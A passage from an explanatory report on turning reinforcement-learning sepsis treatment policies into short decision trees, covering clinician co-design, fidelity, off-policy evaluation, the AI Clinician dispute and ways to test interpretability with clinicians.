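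Thresholds and doses should be in the units that staff use. Developers often rescale measurements before training, so a fitted threshold may be "lactate 0.9 standard deviations above the mean". Someone has to convert this back to 4 mmol/L, or to about 36 mg/dL in hospitals that report lactate that way. A norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute is 7 micrograms per minute for a 70 kg patient, but the nurse may need it as a pump rate in millilitres per hour. The fitting algorithm may return a pressure threshold of 64.3. Rounding it to 65 makes the rule easier to remember but changes the recommendation for a few patients, so the developer should measure fidelity again.

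Time steps cause more trouble. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps are convenient for analysing records, but a nurse may adjust norepinephrine every few minutes to hold a target pressure, while a doctor decides on extra fluid less often. A tree could recommend the target pressure, or whether to start the drug at all, and leave the adjustments to the nurse. A policy with a different interval or kind of action needs a new teacher, not just a refitted tree, because the existing teacher's Q-values estimate what happens when a treatment choice covers four hours. Developers should therefore find out when clinicians change doses before training anything.

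Some leaves should offer a range of doses and an acceptable alternative. Suppose the teacher's Q-values in one leaf are 62 for raising the vasopressor, 61 for giving 250 to 500 mL of fluid, and 40 for doing neither. A tree that displays only "raise the vasopressor" hides a near tie. The tree could instead list every treatment within two points of the best, which resembles Matsson and colleagues' idea of offering the two or three most common treatments in a leaf. The number of options then has to appear next to the fidelity, because a leaf that listed all 25 dose combinations would always include the teacher's choice. Fluid and vasopressor should also have separate lines on the screen, since clinicians sometimes follow only one part of a recommendation.

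The tree's scope should appear above its first question, for example "adults in intensive care, first 72 hours of sepsis, not on dialysis". The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed wanted to know where a model might fall short. They treat children, so a policy trained on adults would not cover their patients. Such a warning is especially important for trees because they return a recommendation for any set of numbers. A patient with a blood pressure of 40 mm Hg goes down the same branch as one with a pressure of 64, even if the training records contained almost nobody at 40.

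To catch patients unlike those in the data, the developer can store how many past patients each leaf contains and the range of their measurements. If a new patient falls outside that range, the screen displays "outside my data" and gives no dose. This check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a common blood pressure and a common lactate that rarely occur together. Comparing the patient with the most similar past patients would catch more of these combinations.

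A clinician who rejects a recommendation should be able to record the reason quickly. In the hypotension study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the notes of 50 patients did not show why clinicians had departed from the policy. A short list next to the recommendation could offer reasons such as "heart failure", "fluid given but not yet charted" and "disagree with the threshold". If clinicians often choose "heart failure" at the same leaf, the developers can consider adding a question about it.

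The drawbacks of such a record are that it requires more clicking, which clinicians in Toronto already complained about, and that it documents AI's part in the decision. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' reactions to AI tools, describes one who preferred not to tell patients about the tool because doing so might suggest that "I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The clinicians in Mingels and Penders' study reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. A hospital should decide who can read the override reasons and how they can be used before it asks anyone to write them.

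### SepsisLab and the steps before a decision

Sometimes a clinician is not ready to choose a dose because a key measurement is missing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) addressed a similar problem in sepsis diagnosis in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. They investigated why clinical experts had abandoned a sepsis prediction module in their electronic record system. They concluded that AI should support the intermediate steps of a decision, such as forming hypotheses and gathering data, rather than only supplying a final answer that competes with the clinician's.

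The SepsisLab prototype estimates how likely a patient is to have sepsis now and in the near future, and displays the uncertainty around each estimate. It then suggests which missing laboratory tests would most reduce that uncertainty, so the clinician has a next step when a prediction is uncertain.

Six clinicians inspected the prototype for usability problems, a method called heuristic evaluation. They appreciated it and thought it made for a better partnership than the existing approach. Their responses are encouraging for the design, but six opinions cannot show that clinicians would diagnose sepsis earlier with it.

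The same idea is easy to apply to a tree. If a measurement is missing, the software can follow both branches and compare the results. For example, a patient might have a pressure of 58 mm Hg, have received 30 mL/kg of fluid, and have an unknown lactate. In the invented tree, both answers to the lactate question lead to raising the vasopressor, and only a high lactate adds a little more fluid. The clinician could therefore raise the vasopressor now and order a lactate test to decide whether to give the extra fluid. If both branches led to the same treatment, the tree would give no reason to order the test. With a neural network, the software would have to estimate how the recommendation might change over the plausible range of lactate values.

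### Short rules that doctors already use

Doctors used short decision rules long before anyone distilled a neural network. The Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues developed in the early 1990s, help emergency doctors decide whether a patient with a painful, injured ankle needs an X-ray. The patient needs one only if pressing on the back edge or tip of either ankle bone hurts, or if the patient could not take four steps just after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department.

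A doctor can apply these rules by feeling the injured area and asking the patient to walk. The rules require no laboratory test or arithmetic, and they settle a decision the doctor has to make anyway. Stiell and colleagues deliberately accepted many unnecessary X-rays to miss almost no important fractures, and a doctor who knows this can judge how far to trust a negative result. A sepsis decision tree should come with a similar account of its likely errors, such as whether it tends to recommend too much fluid or too little.

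Fast-and-frugal trees, decision trees in which every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, have a similar appeal. A tree with three questions has only four leaves. In a well-known example from the 1990s, Green and Mehr proposed a tree for deciding which patients with suspected heart disease to send to a coronary care unit. Patients with a particular change on the electrocardiogram go there at once. Of the rest, those whose main complaint is not chest pain go to an ordinary bed, and one further question about other risk factors decides where the remaining patients go. The invented sepsis tree has the same shape. It is quick to apply, but with four leaves it can recommend only a few different doses. A designer could let each leaf give a direction, such as "raise the vasopressor", rather than a dose, or accept a larger tree.

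Even good short rules often go unused. In a survey that Brehaut and colleagues published in 2005, most Canadian emergency physicians said they usually used the ankle rules, but fewer than half based their decision to order an X-ray mainly on them. Physicians have other reasons to order an X-ray, however readable the rule is. The patient may expect one, a surgeon may want one before seeing the patient, and a missed fracture can lead to a complaint.

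Early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, have a related problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that nobody regards these scores as opaque, but they cite earlier work on a sepsis warning system in which many alerts came with no change that a clinician could act on, even though experts had agreed on the alert threshold. Clinicians learn to ignore a system that sends such alerts. They would probably also learn to ignore a sepsis tree that interrupted them every four hours to recommend "change neither drug". It might be better to show the tree only when a clinician opens the order screen or when its recommendation changes.

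Sepsis dosing policies are also harder to test than the ankle rules. The ankle rules apply once per injury, and an X-ray shows whether there was a fracture, so researchers could test them directly before running trials of their effect on practice. A dosing policy applies repeatedly to the same patient, and no comparable test shows whether a dose was right.

### Designing the tree with clinicians

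Clinicians should take part from the beginning because problems such as late laboratory results and uncharted fluid are easy to miss in a database but obvious on a ward.

1. Observe the work. Someone watches how staff treat sepsis over several shifts, including nights, and notes who changes each dose, how often, and with what information. This settles the time steps and the list of possible inputs before anyone trains the teacher.
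2. Agree on the decision and its owner. "Manage sepsis" is too broad, while "decide whether to give more fluid after the first 30 mL/kg" is specific enough to test. The group names the person who makes this decision and the person who maintains the tree.
3. Draft the tree with clinicians. The developer brings several distilled trees of different sizes, with the fidelity of each, and the clinicians point out missing inputs, odd thresholds and questions that they could not answer at the bedside.
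4. Test it on paper cases. Doctors and nurses who did not help with the draft apply it to written patients. The set should include routine patients, patients like Ruth Silva for whom the policy and usual care diverge, patients outside the stated scope, and some with a missing result.
5. Revise the tree, then repeat the paper test with new cases, since the old ones have become familiar.
6. Test it in the record system. The software first runs on live patients with its output hidden from the people treating them, which is called a silent trial. A nurse may chart a bag of fluid an hour after hanging it, in which case the tree would recommend fluid that the patient has already received.

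This order is an unproven proposal, but parts of it have precedents. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each building on the output of the previous one. They began with 31 participants and added four later. The panel included clinicians, software developers, patients, caregivers and medical students. Participants first described their concerns about AI without a framework. They then ranked possible requirements, applied them to five uses of AI, including treatment recommendations, questioned lawyers, and voted on concrete solutions.

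The participants demanded more transparency for uses they perceived as riskier. They considered human review of automated decisions the most critical requirement, and 84% put it first or rated it as essential. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how explanation methods work did not substantially change what they asked for. They accepted 79 of the 151 proposed solutions without changes. Bjelogrlic and colleagues stress that one self-selected panel cannot represent clinicians or patients in general, and they did not test whether the accepted solutions improved anyone's decisions.

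### When clinicians edit the tree

Clinicians who help draft a tree will want to change it, and any change to a recommendation can make the tree match its teacher less often. Suppose a hospital committee thinks the invented tree recommends too much fluid and lowers the threshold in its second question from 30 to 20 mL/kg. The original tree matches the teacher in 950 of 1,000 test snapshots, a fidelity of 95%. In 80 of the snapshots, the patient has low pressure and has received between 20 and 30 mL/kg. The original tree recommends fluid for all 80 and matches the teacher in 70. The edited tree recommends raising the vasopressor instead and matches in only 10, so fidelity falls to 89%.

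That fall does not show whether the edit was a mistake. The committee may have corrected one of the teacher's errors or removed one of the few places where the teacher improved on usual care. The edited tree is a new policy, so the developers need a new estimate of its effect on patients.

An edit can also affect decisions further down the tree. The 80 patients now reach the lactate question, but the algorithm chose its threshold of 4 mmol/L using only patients who had received at least 30 mL/kg, so it may not suit these 80. The developer can keep the committee's new fluid threshold, refit everything below it to the teacher's recommendations, and show the committee both versions. A log of every edit and its reason lets the developer undo a single change later if the evidence goes against it.

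The committee will probably trust the edited tree more than the original, and so may their colleagues, given how strongly team consensus affected trust in Ríos-Díaz's study. They might do so even if the edit made the tree worse. Clinicians who took no part in the editing should therefore test the new version on patients the committee did not discuss.

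## Does the simplified policy recommend good care?

The hypothetical hospital committee could not use fidelity to judge whether its edit would help patients, because fidelity measures only how closely a tree matches its teacher. Even a perfect copy would repeat any of the teacher's recommendations that don't benefit patients.

### Where the tree and its teacher differ

Lan and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.998, which means the tree disagrees with its teacher on 200 of every 100,000 decisions. If all 200 disagreements fell among the 1% of decisions that concern the sickest patients, the tree would disagree with its teacher on a fifth of those decisions, and overall fidelity would still be 0.998. This could easily happen, because CART picks questions that sort as many snapshots as possible, and few snapshots come from very sick patients.

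Developers should therefore report fidelity for each level of severity, along with the number of patients each figure is based on, since a thousand decisions about very sick patients may come from fewer than a hundred people. They should also report fidelity for each action. Suppose the teacher recommends starting a vasopressor in 500 of the 100,000 decisions, and the tree misses 200 of those starts but agrees with the teacher on every other decision. Its fidelity is again 0.998, yet it misses 40% of the starts the teacher recommended.

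Some disagreements also matter far more than others. A developer can use the teacher's Q-values to estimate how much worse the tree's action is in each one, by subtracting its value from that of the teacher's action. Suppose the tree's action is 1 point worse in 190 of the disagreements, on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100, and 60 points worse in the other 10. Those 10 account for 600 of the 790 points lost. Because the Q-values are the teacher's estimates, this calculation misses cases where the teacher is wrong, but 200 disagreements are few enough for clinicians to read one by one.

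### When the teacher is wrong

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records contained no similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that a treatment clinicians rarely or never tried might do better than treatments with known bad results. A tree distilled from such a policy could have perfect fidelity to it and still recommend minimal treatment for these patients.

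The teacher may also depend on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. On average, the four later policies chose the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. A tree with a fidelity of 0.998 to the original policy would therefore match the other four only about a quarter of the time, and fidelity is no basis for choosing among the five policies.

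### Agreement with recorded care

Papers often call the match between a policy and past treatment "clinician agreement". *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for instance, uses that heading for the share of cases in which a policy picks the recorded action. Clinicians were never shown the policy's advice, though the phrase suggests that they reviewed and approved it. The recorded action is the dose that one clinician gave, perhaps because of something uncharted at the bedside or because the previous shift had set the pump that way.

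The same paper also reports the probability that the policy assigned to the clinician's action, and treats a low probability as a sign that the policy rates the action as poor. This cannot show whether the clinician or the policy was right, because the policy's ratings are what is being tested.

Some recorded decisions also had a different aim from the policy's. Clinicians often stop a vasopressor because the patient or family has chosen comfort care, rather than because the patient has improved. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that historical records don't label which reason applied. It cites studies in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy that learned to stop vasopressors for dying patients would agree well with these records,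 but would be dangerous for a similar patient who wanted full treatment.

High agreement can also come mostly from easy decisions. A policy could match clinicians at every step where they gave no treatment and still differ from them in every emergency. Nor does low agreement show that a policy recommends worse care, since any policy that improved on usual care would have to differ from it somewhere.

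In a related argument based on outcomes, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues tested this reasoning by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose their own learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference was zero. The curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

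This pattern arises because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recorded doses are small compared with the largest ones, so nearly any recommendation is close to what the healthier patients received. The pattern appears even for a random policy, so it is not evidence that a policy is good.

### Estimating outcomes from past patients

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to try to answer this question directly. The most common approach in sepsis research, weighted importance sampling, averages the outcomes of past patients whose treatment happened to follow the new policy. It gives extra weight to patients who received treatments that clinicians rarely chose, because these few patients represent everyone who would receive those treatments under the new policy.

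The weight of patient *n* is a product over all the decisions in that patient's history:

w_n = ∏_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

Here π_e is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action in that state, and π_b is the probability that clinicians would choose it, estimated from the records. The estimated value of the policy is then

V = Σ w_n R_n / Σ w_n

where R_n is the patient's total reward. A decision tree normally recommends one treatment per leaf, so π_e is 1 for that treatment and 0 for every other. A single mismatch therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero.

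This invented example has five patients, two decisions each, and the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Patient | Doses that match the tree | Clinicians' probability of each dose | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | +100 |
| B | both | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | +100 |
| C | both | 0.25, 0.25 | 16 | −100 |
| D | first only | not needed | 0 | −100 |
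| E | neither | not needed | 0 | +100 |

The average recorded reward is +20. The estimate for the tree is (400 + 400 − 1,600) / 24, or about −33, so the tree looks much worse than the clinicians. If patient C had survived, the estimate would have been +100.

The effective sample size shows this fragility. A standard formula for it is (Σ w_n)² / Σ w_n². Here it gives 24² / (4² + 4² + 16²) = 2, so the five patients provide about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

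Longer histories make the problem much worse. Suppose a tree matches recorded care in 80% of steps and the matches are independent. The chance that a ten-step history matches throughout is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and for the AI Clinician's maximum of 18 steps it is under 2%. Real matches cluster in stable patients who need little treatment, so more histories match throughout than this calculation suggests, but those histories are poorly suited to judging how to treat a crisis.

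Gottesman and colleagues counted how many of the 3,855 patients in a test set had a weight above zero and so contributed to the estimate. Under their learned policy, an average of 25 did. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole test set. Even under a policy that always chose clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had weights above zero. The researchers recommend that anyone using this method examine the weights before trusting the estimate.

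They also suggest evaluating policies that allow more than one treatment in each state. This would help with trees whose leaves list two or three acceptable options. If the listed options covered 95% of recorded doses, about 60% of ten-step histories would keep some weight. However, the developer would have to assume how often clinicians would pick each option, and the estimate would hold only if that assumption were correct.

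Other estimators fill the gaps with a model's predictions of what would have happened. Gottesman and colleagues compared several of them over 50 random splits of their data. The purely model-based estimates were far too high. Some reached 70, although a value of about 50 would mean that no patient died. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a model with importance weights, gave the learned policy a higher value than the physicians' policy. That apparent advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used weights without the model.

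*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers had defined states, actions and rewards. In some set-ups, random policies beat the trained ones.

Researchers now take more precautions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) bases its main estimate for 500 test stays on a weighted doubly robust estimator with three fitted Q models, which predict the reward of following a given policy. The researchers trained these models separately from the one that helps select treatments, so they did not evaluate the policy with the same model that had shaped it. But both kinds of model learn from hospital records and can inherit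 the same gaps. *EHR-MPC* (2026) adds tests on simulated patients, which avoid vanishing weights but depend on how realistic the simulator is.

The most useful comparison for a distilled tree would apply the same estimator to the tree, its teacher and recorded care, using the same patients, and report the results by severity. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) similarly estimates the difference between AI-recommended and recorded treatment for cases of different complexity.

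### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the value of the AI Clinician. They repeated their procedure 500 times, and in most runs a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors also scored higher than the clinicians. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test".

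Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than clinicians do, so the same bias could not explain its score. Their explanation of the no-drug result is convincing, and Gottesman and colleagues, whose co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the same effect a year earlier. But Komorowski and colleagues also accept that this method can rank an obviously bad policy above clinicians. The AI Clinician might have benefited from a different selection of patients, and ruling that out would require checking which patients were weighted most heavily in its evaluation.

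Jeter and colleagues also argued that the method barely tests the AI Clinician on the hardest cases. If a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the clinicians, but it hardly affected the AI Clinician's score if the AI Clinician would have chosen different doses. Komorowski and colleagues replied that little can be inferred whenever the two policies differ, whichever was right, and that nothing indicated a bias towards the least sick patients. That is a fair defence against the charge of bias, but it leaves the policy's value unknown where its advice differs from what clinicians did.

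**Confounding.** A confounder is a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, such as a decision to move to comfort care. Importance weights adjust only for factors in the recorded state. If doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked grey and clammy, but nobody charted it, the drug would appear more harmful than it is. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder, so clinicians have to judge whether anything important is missing.

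**Sparse data.** To defend the AI Clinician's safety, Komorowski and colleagues showed that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of its 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. A match on an action with a 5% probability multiplies a patient's weight by 20, and two such matches multiply it by 400. Excluding very rare actions prevents the most extreme recommendations, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate.

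The AI Clinician was rewarded only for survival. Jeter and colleagues thought it should also have been rewarded for short-term goals such as an adequate blood pressure, because otherwise it might not learn when a patient needs a vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues pointed to trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and to others in which improving a short-term measurement led to worse survival. They have the better argument about what matters to patients, but a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of the earlier doses helped. The problem is still open, and Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, describe rewards as hard to design because the outcomes that matter are sparse and delayed.

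The two groups also disagreed about the four-hour time steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within four hours, so the averaged record may show a vasopressor given at normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data. Sun later found, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, that steps of one and two hours gave the best overall performance and stability in one of two training set-ups.

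Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mm Hg for hours while their model recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence against the AI Clinician itself, because the example was a single patient and they had trained their own model, with one-hour steps, on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also noted that this patient's real clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device", so both groups agreed that it should not yet guide treatment.

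### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their model made one yes-or-no decision an hour for up to 120 hours. They developed it with 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

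In the external hospitals, the model would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). Using weighted importance sampling, the model's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions matched the model's (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

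The adjustment makes this stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had. Komorowski and colleagues had also used records from many hospitals and compared doses with deaths, but, as Jeter and colleagues pointed out, their comparison did not account for how sick the patients already were. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested their own result thoroughly, and it did not always hold. Among the 628 Californian test patients, the difference in reward was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which includes zero. The association with mortality lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps, and again when they gave equal weight to every part of the reward (survival, lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and norepinephrine dose). Both are modelling choices, so a benefit that depends on them is fragile.

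They also calculated how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away the result. The E-value was 1.46, meaning the confounder would need to be associated with matching the model and with the risk of death, each by a factor of about 1.46. A confounder in intensive care could plausibly be that strong. The model had no data on the source of the infection or on when clinicians brought that source under control, and the researchers acknowledge that early vasopressin may simply be a sign of closer monitoring.

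The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality. Those trials make a large benefit from earlier use less likely, but they do not refute the model, because none identified the best time to start the drug. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah concludes that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before bedside use.

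Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three one-line rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, and all three were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' actual decisions. These rules were hand-written, and a tree distilled from the model might do better. The model's four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. All four are available at the bedside, so researchers could distil a short tree that uses only these inputs and test it in the same way.

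### Checks that a short tree allows

Clinicians can check a short tree without relying on past outcomes, most simply by reading every branch. If the tree has eight leaves, a committee can discuss each recommendation in one meeting. If the tree had copied the mistake that Gottesman and colleagues found, one branch would read something like "if the SOFA score is very high, give neither drug", and any intensive care doctor would question it. Clinicians are less likely to catch advice that is wrong but plausible. A committee might accept a lactate threshold of 4 mmol/L without noticing that 3 would save more patients, or approve a familiar rule because its members share the habit that produced it.

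Clinicians can also write down limits that no recommendation may break, and a program can test the tree against them. Each leaf covers a region defined by a few thresholds, so the program can check whether that region overlaps with one where the leaf's recommendation is forbidden. The check applies to every possible patient, including patients with combinations of measurements that never appear in the records.

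The invented tree from earlier passes one such test because it never starts or raises a vasopressor when the pressure is 65 mm Hg or higher. Doing so was one of the errors Jeter and colleagues feared from the AI Clinician. The tree fails a test of the limit "no extra fluid for a patient with fluid in the lungs". It has no question about the lungs, so the program will flag the leaves that give fluid.

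These tests find only violations of limits that somebody thought to write, and they examine one decision at a time. The invented tree recommends a little more fluid whenever blood pressure is low and lactate is above 4, even after the initial 30 mL/kg. If "a little" means 250 mL, each dose may be within the limit, but 18 consecutive doses would add up to 4.5 litres.

Model checking can examine such sequences. Gross applied COOL-MC to a sepsis benchmark with 717 states, built from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The software calculated that the best possible policy in this model gave a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst 0.633, and that no policy could reduce the chance of passing through a state of low blood pressure below 0.53. A trained neural network matched the best possible survival probability. The software also calculated how often the network escalated treatment. About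 54% of simulated patients received the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor at some point, and 10% received the maximum of both.

The network scored perfectly, but it may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Gross scrambled each input in turn, measured how much the network's choices changed, and found that the most important input in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Relying on past doses works in a model where they are correlated with illness, but it could fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently. A clinician would probably see this dependence immediately in a short tree, because the previous fluid dose would appear in or near the first question.

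Gross checked a neural network, but the same software could apply a distilled tree to the model and calculate, for example, how often the tree would give more than four litres of fluid. The answer would be exact for the model, but only as accurate for real patients as the model is. The benchmark groups patients into clusters, as the AI Clinician does, and its probabilities come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Model checking cannot detect a confounder that distorted those probabilities, or a change in practice since then.

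## How can interpretability be measured with clinicians?

A committee can catch a faulty branch only if its members read the tree correctly. One way to test this is to ask people questions about the tree and score their answers. Counting the leaves does not show whether members will read the tree correctly, and the developer is a poor judge because he or she already knows how it works.

### Three levels of evaluation

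*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations of interpretability into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use a system work on its real task or a shortened version of it. For a sepsis policy, intensive care clinicians would choose doses. A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do, such as following a set of rules with invented drug names. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal measure, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree.

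Each level of evaluation supports a different claim about a distilled policy. Counting leaves can show that one tree is smaller than another. An experiment with lay people can show that one layout is quicker to follow than another, but lay people can't tell when a dose is dangerous. Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether they dose better with the tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, and they consider measures that don't involve people most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model.

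Many papers on policy distillation base their claims of interpretability on the type of model alone. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), for instance, presents an algorithm for extracting an interpretable policy and gives a linear policy as an example. A linear policy multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. A doctor could probably follow one with three measurements, but one with 48 would be unusable at the bedside.

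Doshi-Velez and Kim classify an evaluation as application-grounded even if experts do only part of the real task, so a test in which intensive care doctors choose doses for patients described in writing qualifies. Such a test still leaves out the interruptions, the missing results and the patient's appearance that doctors deal with in real care.

### Four tasks for one sepsis tree

The invented tree from earlier can illustrate such a test. When the mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg, the tree recommends fluid up to 30 mL/kg and then a higher vasopressor dose, with a little extra fluid if the lactate is above 4 mmol/L. (This is not medical advice.) The first three questions below concern a patient who has a pressure of 58 mm Hg and a lactate of 3 mmol/L and has already received 35 mL/kg of fluid.

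| Task | Question to the clinician | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | What will the tree recommend? | Raise the vasopressor only |
| Say what would alter it | Which single change would add fluid while still raising the vasopressor? | A lactate above 4 |
| Find a planted error | This copy of the tree adds fluid when the lactate is 4 or lower. Is anything wrong with it? | Yes, the two lactate leaves are the wrong way round |
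| Decide when not to use it | The patient is on dialysis, which the tree's stated scope excludes. Should you follow the tree? | No |

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first task forward simulation and the second counterfactual simulation. Both test simulatability, and the score is the share of answers that match the tree, even where the tree is wrong. If the tree has four leaves, a clinician who guesses is right about 25% of the time. Clinicians can also do better than chance without reading the tree, because many of its recommendations are what they would do anyway. To account for this, the researcher can measure how much predictions improve after clinicians see the tree, and can include patients for whom the tree departs from usual care.

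In the planted-error test, the share of errors found is misleading on its own. Suppose each clinician reviews ten faulty trees and ten sound ones. One doctor flags nine faulty trees and six sound ones, while another flags seven faulty trees and one sound one. The first doctor found more errors but is worse at telling faulty trees from sound ones, and would probably reject a lot of good advice. The errors should also vary in difficulty. Almost any intensive care clinician would question a branch that lowers the vasopressor dose as blood pressure falls, but a lactate threshold of 6 instead of 4 might go unnoticed.

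The last task needs the same two-sided scoring, because a clinician who never uses the tree would get every out-of-scope patient right. A panel should agree on the answers in advance, because some patients are borderline, such as one whose lactate measurement is five hours old.

Time matters in all four tasks. A tree that takes three minutes to apply is of little use to a nurse treating a patient whose blood pressure is falling. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate six items, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. They can measure confidence by asking clinicians how likely each of their answers is to be right. A doctor who claims 90% confidence in each of 20 answers and gets 14 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers should also report confidence in wrong answers separately,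 because a clinician who is sure of a misreading is less likely to check it.

### Trees against lists of rules

Osbert Bastani, who co-developed VIPER, had earlier tested extracted trees on people. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a random forest to predict diabetes risk from the records of 578 patients and extracted a 31-node decision tree that approximated it. They compared this tree with a rule list (a chain of if-then-else statements) extracted from the same forest. Their participants were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about doctors.

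The students answered five questions about each model. One asked how the model would classify a certain patient, and another asked which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target. They answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), even though it was much larger than the list. One question about the list required them to see that only its first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% got this right, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. Each line in a rule list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader has to keep track of those failures, whereas a reader of a tree only has to follow the branch.

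The students also answered three questions about a policy for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, using either a 15-node tree or a set of rules. They did no worse with the tree than with the rules, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a correct reading of the simple model was true of the forest. It was for all four diabetes questions they could check with the tree, and for three of four with the rule list. A developer who uses a tree to explain a teacher policy needs this check as well as a user test, because a clinician can read the tree correctly and still be wrong about the teacher. The check is unnecessary if the tree itself issues the recommendation.

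The most useful finding for medicine came from an interview with one physician. In a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified people as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice about their risk. The data supported this, because patients in that group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. A student could have read that branch correctly and seen nothing odd in it, which is a good reason to have clinicians do the error-finding task.

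### What makes rules slow to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity make explanations harder to use. They recruited 900 lay people online for six experiments and invented a world where a computer recommends either recipes or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used sets of written rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether it would differ if the alien's condition changed.

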